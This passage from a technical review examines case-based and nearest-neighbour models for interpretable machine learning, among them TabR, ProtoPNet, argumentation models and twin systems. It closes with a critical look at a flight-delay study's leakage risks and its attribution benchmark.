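TabR can list its 96 cases and the share it gave each one. Gorishniy and colleagues measured these shares in an intermediate version of the model, which also counted the query as a case. On average, houses within 10 kilometres of the queried house received 77% of the total. On the weather data, places within 200 kilometres received 25%, although the features didn't include coordinates. The model had learned from other measurements which places were close together, and a list of feature weights could not have shown this.

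The list also helped reveal a mistake in the data. On a set of Facebook posts, TabR outperformed every competitor by a suspiciously large margin and often gave a single case a very large share of the total weight. Gorishniy and colleagues found that many test posts had near-copies in the training set, and that these copies received about 35% of the weight on average.

However, although an analyst can see which cases TabR retrieved, nobody can recompute its prediction from those cases and their outcomes. The layers after retrieval also use the query's own description, and the correction term changes what each outcome contributes. When Gorishniy and colleagues removed the part of the correction that acts on the outcome, without retraining, the error on diamonds rose from 0.133 to 0.364, which is worse than k-NN. An analyst can look up a retrieved diamond's price, but the model alters that price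 before using it.

A designer can still add new cases to TabR's store without retraining, as in the retain step of case-based reasoning. A preliminary test on the full weather data, with more than three million cases, suggested that this works.

### Nearest neighbours among the tabular models of 2026

Nearest-neighbour methods look weaker under stricter testing. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met other requirements, such as size and licence. Only 39 of the 300 datasets used to test ModernNCA passed. In the main ranking, k-NN came last, behind linear models, and ModernNCA came just behind three boosted-tree programs. Several of the researchers had developed models in the comparison, though not ModernNCA.

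Erickson and colleagues found that *tabular foundation models* were the most accurate on the smaller datasets. Developers train these large neural networks in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, the model reads the stored rows, their outcomes and the query, then makes a prediction without further training. According to *TabICLv2*, such models had replaced boosted trees at the top of the benchmarks by 2026. In June, Google released one called TabFM, which Kong and Das (2026) present in *Introducing TabFM* as a way to classify rows and predict numbers in a new table without fitting a model to it.

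The ranking changes quickly. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, updated October 2026) tested models on 19 datasets and ranked LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 as the top three, followed by TabFM. XGBoost came last, below logistic regression, which suggests it might have done better with more tuning. The test included no nearest-neighbour model. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks still tend to do better on very large tables, tables with many features and data that change over time. Flight-delay data can fall into the last group, because schedules and weather change with the seasons.

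Like k-NN, a foundation model predicts from stored rows, but it has no fixed list of feature weights. It passes information between the rows many times, so by the final step its description of one flight also contains information about others. The amount of attention the model gives each row therefore does not show how much that row contributed to the prediction. To find a row's exact effect, a person has to delete the row and run the model again, which does not require retraining.

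### Prototype networks for images

The pixels of a photograph have no useful individual weights, so an interpretable image model has only the cases to offer. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019 under the title *This Looks Like That*. To identify a bird, a network divides the photo into a grid and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then compares the patches with learned prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype gets a score from its closest patch:

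similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here d is the distance between the patch and the prototype, and ε is a small constant, so the score is high when d is close to zero. For each species, a final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. During training, the program replaces every prototype with the closest patch from a training photo of the same species. The explanation can then show, for example, a wing in the new photo beside a similar wing in a training photo, and a person can redo the final sum.

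Rudin and colleagues list ProtoPNet among the image models that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. In the original tests on birds, though, accuracy fell slightly with some networks, by up to 3.5 percentage points compared with the same network without prototypes, and rose slightly with others.

The main weakness is that images the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that imperceptible changes to a photo could make a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly. They also found that JPEG compression could alter the network's measure of similarity between images that looked the same to a person. In a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people's similarity ratings often differed from the network's, and the explanations made both correct and incorrect predictions believable. This agrees with the butterfly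 experiment, where an ordinary network's nearest examples helped people less than random ones.

A prototype network uses real image patches as prototypes, but a person may misunderstand why an image matches them. Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2021. Their method changes the colour, texture or shape in an image and measures how much its similarity to a prototype falls. The result resembles a list of named-feature weights for that prototype, but it is a post-hoc estimate that the network doesn't use in its computation.

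### Cases that support or attack each other

Another group of models tries to keep both the cases and the feature weights. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, treat every stored case as an argument for its own outcome. Cases with the same outcome can support each other, and cases with different outcomes can attack each other. Their model, Gradual AA-CBR, first gives each case a score:

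h(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₘxₘ

Each feature has one visible weight θ. A case with a higher score counts as more exceptional and can attack or support cases with lower scores. A new query weakens cases more exceptional than itself. The remaining attacks and supports pass along chains to one final argument per class, and the strongest final argument gives the prediction.

Unlike distance weights, these weights can be negative. They act much like the coefficients of a linear regression because the model compares cases only by their total scores. With weights of 1 for previous-leg delay and 0.5 for congestion, flight A (0.90 and 0.20) scores 1.0. A flight with a delay of 0.60 and congestion of 0.80 also scores 1.0, so the model treats the two as identical.

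The model's accuracy was 98% on mushrooms, 86% on brain tumours, 95% on breast cancer and 97% on iris flowers. A neural network with no hidden layers reached 99%, 85%, 98% and 97%. Such a network is a linear classifier, so the results don't show that the model can compete with deep networks or boosted trees. These are also the best results Gould and Toni observed, and training often failed. The model usually begins by predicting the same class for everything and can get stuck there. It learned from 79% of the starting points on iris flowers, 16% on breast cancer and 11% on brain tumours. Getting one working model for brain tumours would therefore take about nine attempts on average.

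Both halves of the trace remain, but the case half becomes very large. The brain tumour model had 364 training cases, which form 66,066 pairs, and an attack or a support can link almost any pair.

The successor, *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026), drops the weights on named features and replaces the single score with features from a neural network, usually 64 or 128 of them. It also keeps only five representative cases per class, so a model for seven types of forest stores 35 of the original 581,012 records. A person can look through all of these cases, but most of what the model has learned must then be in the network.

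On five of six tabular datasets, Deep Arguing's F1 score was within 1.3 points of that of a neural network with hidden layers. On the sixth, a set of chess endgames, Deep Arguing scored 75.9 and the network scored 82.4. Deep Arguing beat the comparison networks on three image datasets, but one of those networks scored only 93.5 on handwritten digits, a task where simple networks routinely exceed 99% accuracy.

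The older model ran out of memory on five of the six tables. On the brain tumour data, it scored only 34.1, compared with an F1 score of 86 in the 2025 paper. The set-ups differed, since the 2026 version used a larger network to compute the score, but Gould and Toni again found that the model tended to predict a single class. The only design in this group that kept visible weights on named features was therefore also the hardest to train.

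## Borrowing weights from a more complex model

A designer can also keep one visible weight per feature but take the weights from a black-box model. The designer trains the black box, measures how much each feature affects its predictions, and uses the results as weights for k-NN on the same data. If k-NN then makes the predictions, a person can still trace each one. In a *twin system*, the black box makes the predictions and k-NN only retrieves similar cases to explain them, so the explanation is post hoc.

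Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, checked 1,102 search results for systems that pair a neural network with case-based reasoning in this way. They found 34 papers describing 21 such systems. The earliest date from 1999, when a South Korean group began comparing ways to extract weights from a network. The group's *sensitivity* method sets a feature to zero in each training case and uses the average change in the network's prediction as the feature's global weight. The group later found that local weights worked much better, but the network it trained to produce them made no predictions, so it could not be half of a twin system.

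### New weights for each query

*A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) presents a system that computes local feature weights for any black box. The system makes copies of the query, changing one feature in each, and records the black box's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more influence to the copies closest to the query. The size of each coefficient becomes that feature's weight, and k-NN uses the weights to retrieve a real case from the training data.

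Suppose a black box forecasts take-off delay as the larger of two numbers: 45 times the previous-leg delay, or 12 times the congestion. For the four stored flights, it forecasts 40.5, 36, 4.5 and 9.6 minutes, close to their true delays of 40, 35, 5 and 8. For the query, with a previous-leg delay of 0.70 and congestion of 0.30, it forecasts 31.5 minutes. Small changes in congestion don't affect this forecast, so the method gives all the weight to previous-leg delay. For a flight with no previous-leg delay and heavy congestion, it would give all the weight to congestion.

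Nugent and Cunningham tried the method on a neural network that predicts blood alcohol. The network predicted a level of 26 for a man who drank 9.9 units in 200 minutes. The system retrieved the case of a man with a level of 21 who drank 9.6 units in 270 minutes, and added a note that less alcohol and more time both lower the level. For someone who had drunk nothing, the system found that only the amount of alcohol mattered, which a single set of global weights could not have shown. Nugent and Cunningham considered these explanations convincing but did not test them on users.

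They argue that explaining a black box with real cases avoids a weakness of simple rules, which often approximate it poorly. A retrieved record is true whatever the black box does, but its relevance depends on the weights, which come from a linear approximation that can also be poor. Using only the size of each coefficient also discards its sign. If lateness depends on previous-leg delay minus spare time, the two coefficients are equal and opposite, so the weights are equal and k-NN again can't distinguish flight F from flight G.

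### Comparing contributions instead of feature values

Kenny and Keane (2019) tested seven weighting methods in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*. Three produce global weights, and a fourth is Nugent and Cunningham's method. The other three compare each feature's contribution to the network's output instead of the feature's value, much as Weerts and colleagues did with SHAP values for fraud alerts.

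In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. The squared distance between the contributions of a query q and a case c is therefore

b₁²(q₁ − c₁)² + b₂²(q₂ − c₂)² + …

where each b is a coefficient. This is the weighted Euclidean distance with the squared coefficients as global weights. In a neural network, the coefficients change from place to place, so the query and the case can have different ones. Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with three existing methods that work backwards through the network from its output.

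For the black box that takes the larger of two numbers, the contributions are easy to work out.

| Flight | Contribution of previous-leg delay | Contribution of congestion | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 31.5 | 0 | – |
| A | 40.5 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 36.0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.5 | 0 | 27.0 |
| D | 0 | 9.6 | 32.9 |

The two nearest flights are B and A, the same as with weights of 4 and 0.25. A person can still see why these flights are nearest, but needs the black box to compute the contributions.

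Kenny and Keane measured *agreement*, the share of test cases for which k-NN and the network predict the same class. The next table gives the average agreement in percent on seven tabular datasets, three multi-class and four binary. DeepLIFT was the best of the three contribution methods.

| Weights | More than two classes | Two classes | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 94.7 | 91.1 |
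| Sensitivity (global) | 93.3 | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| Perturbation (global) | 92.6 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
| Connection weights (global) | – | 95.4 | – |
| Nugent and Cunningham's method (local) | 89.8 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepLIFT contributions (local) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

On average, global weights agreed with the network more often than equal weights did, though both global methods did slightly worse on a thyroid dataset. Nugent and Cunningham's local method had lower average agreement than the global methods, so using local weights was not enough to improve agreement. Comparing contributions gave clearly higher agreement. Kenny and Keane found the same on images, where average agreement rose from 84.9% to 99.6% when they compared contributions instead of the network's internal values. They continued testing weighting methods in a 2021 journal paper.

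Part of this advantage may come from how the contributions were calculated. When there were more than two classes, the program calculated each case's contributions towards the class that the network had already predicted for it, so they carried information about the answer that k-NN was supposed to match. Kenny and Keane suggest instead that the extra parameters in the last layer of a multi-class network help to separate the classes. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The two-class results are probably a fairer guide to DeepLIFT's advantage, and there it beats the best global method by only 1.7 points.

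Kenny and Keane also removed every training case that the network misclassified. The label of each remaining case therefore matched the network's prediction, which made it easier for the twin to agree with the network. Keeping the misclassified cases lowered agreement but hardly changed the ranking of the methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which weights to borrow than about how often a twin would agree with its network in practice.

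### Agreement without the same reasons

The black box in the flight example uses a formula that contains no stored cases. A and B both left late, as it forecasts for the query, but deleting both flights would leave the forecast at 31.5 minutes. The two flights could have influenced the forecast only through training, and their closeness to the query doesn't measure that influence. Kenny and Keane accept this limit and describe twin systems as closer to justifying a prediction than to showing how the network made it.

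High agreement with the network can be a warning sign. Bayrak and Bach (2023), in *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, built a twin that uses a separate set of SHAP weights for each class. On a wine-quality dataset, the twin's most similar case supported 1,930 of the network's 1,950 test predictions. The network was right only 76.7% of the time, so at least 430 of its wrong predictions came with a supporting case. Bayrak and Bach's quality measure penalises a twin whose rate of support is far from the network's accuracy.

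### Splitting a network's decision among cases

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, looked for cases inside the network's own computation. They started from *case-based decision theory*, in which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler describe the value of an action as a weighted sum of past results:

U(x, a) = Σ ωᵢ(x) rᵢ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the result of action a in case i, and ωᵢ(x) is the relevance of that case to the present situation x. Relevance can't be negative.

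Yan and colleagues freeze a trained network and take φ(x), the list of numbers in its last hidden layer. For each action, they fit a new linear model that predicts the past results from these numbers. A prediction fitted by least squares is always a weighted sum of the results used to fit it, so the fitted score splits exactly among the training cases:

Q(x, a) = Σ αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a), where αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀG⁻¹φ(x) and G = Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

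The coefficients α are the same for every action. In the experiments, Yan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large weights, which changes G slightly. The split is exact for the fitted model, but the network uses its own last layer, so its scores can differ from the fitted model's.

Suppose, for example, that three flights have hidden-layer values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and left 40, 10 and 35 minutes late. For a query with values of (1, 0), the coefficients are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3, and the forecast is 26.7 − 3.3 + 11.7 = 35 minutes (allowing for rounding). Because the second coefficient is negative, the forecast would fall by a minute if the second flight had left 3 minutes later, so that flight doesn't work as a precedent.

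For this reason, Yan and colleagues treat the coefficients as relevance only if none of them is negative. In an electricity-bidding task, all 250 inputs they checked failed this condition, and on average 44% of the coefficients were negative. Every query also failed in an artificial task where a case-based rule had generated the results, even though the fitted scores had a correlation of 0.996 with the rule's scores. The split can therefore reproduce case-based decisions almost perfectly even when its coefficients cannot be read as the relevance of each case.

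Under their consistency theorem, the fitted model and the network must choose the same action if the two models' scores differ by at most ε on every action and the fitted model's best action leads by more than 2ε. In one bidding example, the fitted model scored a low bid at 14.06 and a medium bid at 6.07, while the network scored them at 13.91 and 7.35. The fitted model's lead of 7.99 is more than twice the largest difference on any action, 1.29, so the theorem applies.

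Across three tasks with real inputs and constructed results, the fitted model chose the same action as the network for 95% to 99% of inputs. The theorem guaranteed the match for 80% to 96%. But a matching choice is weak evidence of which cases mattered. In the bidding task, Yan and colleagues also compared the network with a separate rule that uses the 50 most similar cases. The two chose the same bid 95.9% of the time, yet their scores for the most aggressive bid had a correlation of only 0.112.

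A short list of cases can also mislead. In the bidding example, the three displayed cases in favour of the low bid and the three against it add up to −0.70, which would favour the medium bid. The low bid wins because the rest of the 13,432 training cases add 8.70. In the artificial task, removing the ten strongest supporting cases and refitting the linear model had no clear effect on the lead. This result applies only to the linear model, because Yan and colleagues did not retrain the network without those cases.

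### The flight-delay study

Ahmed and colleagues planned to build a twin system for XGBoost, but the k-NN half had the smaller error. They used data from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, on flights between May and October 2019. After trying 288 combinations of settings, they trained XGBoost on 5,903,743 records from May to August and tested it on 158,147 records from the first five days of September and October.

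Ahmed and colleagues then used XGBoost's importance scores as global weights in a k-NN model with k = 3. The table shows the errors they report. Their conclusion gives the k-NN model's error as 5.82 minutes instead of 5.88.

| | k-NN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.88 min | 9.22 min |
| Standard deviation of the error | 8.22 min | 8.91 min |
| Forecasts within 2 minutes | 41% | 16% |
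| Forecasts within 5 minutes | 64% | 38% |

They also report average errors of 0.52 minutes for k-NN and 2.72 minutes for XGBoost on the 67,495 most accurately predicted records. They selected these records for having small errors, so the comparison isn't further evidence that k-NN is better.

The result seems to contradict the study's own statement that global weights may limit accuracy. However, the two models probably made their forecasts from different information, which would weaken the result as a counterexample.

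### Which flights served as neighbours?

XGBoost learned from flights up to August and forecast flights in September and October. Ahmed and colleagues instead scored k-NN by leave-one-out testing, and they don't say which flights were in the store it retrieved cases from. The error counts add up to 158,147, so the forecasts were for the test records. A store of only May to August flights would not have contained those records, so there would have been no query to leave out. The store therefore probably included the other test records, alone or with the earlier months.

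In that case, k-NN could use the outcomes of other flights on the same day, including flights that left after the query flight. If a storm delayed every departure from an airport one afternoon, the other delayed flights would be excellent neighbours. An airline would not yet know most of those delays when making its forecast. XGBoost also had no outcomes from those days.

A more serious possibility is that a flight's neighbours included other records of the same flight. Dalmau, Ballerini and colleagues describe the same kind of data in *Improving the Predictability of Take-off Times with Machine Learning*. EUROCONTROL's system sends a new message whenever an event changes a flight's details, so one flight can produce several messages before take-off. These messages share the same actual take-off time and many of the same feature values. Leave-one-out testing removes only one of them, so if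 three others remain, k-NN with k = 3 can average three nearly correct answers. Dalmau and colleagues used only the latest message from each flight for their own boosted-tree model.

Ahmed and colleagues mention no such step, and their training data almost certainly contain repeated flights. Figures from Dalmau and colleagues imply about 10.3 million flights in Europe in 2017, or 28,000 a day. The training data have 48,000 records a day, too many for each to be a different flight, even in a busy summer. The test data have only about 15,800 a day, and Ahmed and colleagues don't explain how they chose them, so the test records could be a sample with few repeats or many.

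Repeated flights could explain why such a large share of k-NN forecasts are within 2 minutes, but so could good precedents. Dalmau and colleagues cite two earlier models of individual flight delays with average errors of about 8 and 8.5 minutes. Those models used other data, but an error of 5.88 minutes is low enough to justify checking for copies, as Gorishniy and colleagues did when TabR performed suspiciously well on Facebook posts.

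A fair test would give both models only flights from May to August and score them on the later flights. It should also include k-NN with equal weights, which Ahmed and colleagues don't report. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether XGBoost's importance scores helped or whether k-NN would have had a small error with any reasonable weights.

### SHAP, LIME and a rescaled benchmark

Ahmed and colleagues also used the k-NN model to judge SHAP's and LIME's explanations of XGBoost. SHAP's contributions summed to within a few millionths of a minute of XGBoost's forecast, while LIME's missed it by 8.62 minutes on average. That gap was almost as large as XGBoost's own error in forecasting the delays.

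To check whether the contributions went to the right features, Ahmed and colleagues needed similar numbers from k-NN. They multiplied each of the query's feature values by its weight, then rescaled the products to add up to the forecast:

contribution of feature j = forecast × xⱼwⱼ / (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …)

They compared the resulting ranking of features with those from SHAP and LIME, using a score that equals 1 when two rankings match. On all test records, SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.82. On the 67,495 most accurate records, SHAP scored 0.82 and LIME 0.77. SHAP's near-perfect sums therefore did not give it a similar advantage in ranking the features.

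The formula is a doubtful benchmark because k-NN uses the differences between flights, not the size of the query's own values. Suppose a flight has no previous-leg delay and congestion of 0.30. With weights of 4 and 0.25, k-NN averages C and D and forecasts 6.5 minutes. The formula assigns all 6.5 minutes to congestion because the previous-leg delay is zero. If previous-leg delay had no weight, k-NN would retrieve C and A and forecast 22.5 minutes. The aircraft's punctual arrival therefore lowered the forecast by 16 minutes, but the formula attributes none of this reduction to previous-leg delay.

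Ahmed and colleagues don't know whether rescaling k-NN in this way gives a valid benchmark, and they conclude that their results can't establish that any of the contributions is correct. They also point out that SHAP explains XGBoost rather than k-NN, so a difference from the k-NN ranking isn't necessarily an error.

Four of the five researchers returned to the benchmark in 2025. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues tested it on synthetic flight data by deleting features and measuring how the predictions changed. Based on this test, they consider the benchmark valid. But the formula is the same, so a feature with a value of zero still always has a contribution of zero.

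### The dispute over a trade-off

Ahmed and colleagues present their result as another counterexample to a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They also cite a study of mammograms in which experts noticed that a classifier was reaching its answers for the wrong reasons. After the researchers brought its features into line with medical knowledge, the interpretable model became more accurate.

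Rudin and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should compare models after the whole process of cleaning data, choosing features and correcting mistakes, not after a single round of training. People can find mistakes more easily in an interpretable model, so it may improve more during this process. Rudin and colleagues also argue that if a very large number of models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them.

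Requiring a model to be interpretable may reduce accuracy because it limits which models can be used. If every model in a simple class also belongs to a larger class, the best model in the larger class is at least as accurate. With limited data, though, a program may overfit instead of finding that best model, so the simple model can still be more accurate.

Experiments suggest that the cost is often real for k-NN. It came last in the main TabArena ranking, and it was the least accurate of five models in Bayrak and Bach's wine test:

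| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| k-NN | 74.9 |
| Neural network | 76.7 |
| Decision tree | 77.6 |
| Boosted trees | 83.9 |
| Random forest | 84.8 |

The single decision tree, which a person can follow if it is small, slightly beat the neural network, so interpretability alone doesn't determine how the models rank. Both ensembles were still at least 6 points ahead of the tree. Bayrak and Bach did not test k-NN's accuracy with borrowed global weights, so their result doesn't show how much of the gap such weights could close.

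Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different claims. A single sound counterexample would refute the claim that interpretable models are always less accurate, but whether k-NN with global weights is usually less accurate than boosted trees depends on results across many datasets. Evidence that k-NN is less accurate would not refute Rudin and colleagues either, because another interpretable model might do better on the same data.

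Ahmed and colleagues recommend that designers use k-NN alone when it is the most accurate model and a twin system when it isn't. Under this rule, the trace itself has no value. If a fair test showed XGBoost to be one minute more accurate, an airline that switched to a twin system would gain that minute but could no longer recompute forecasts from the retrieved flights. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much a minute of error matters and whether anyone needs to check individual forecasts.
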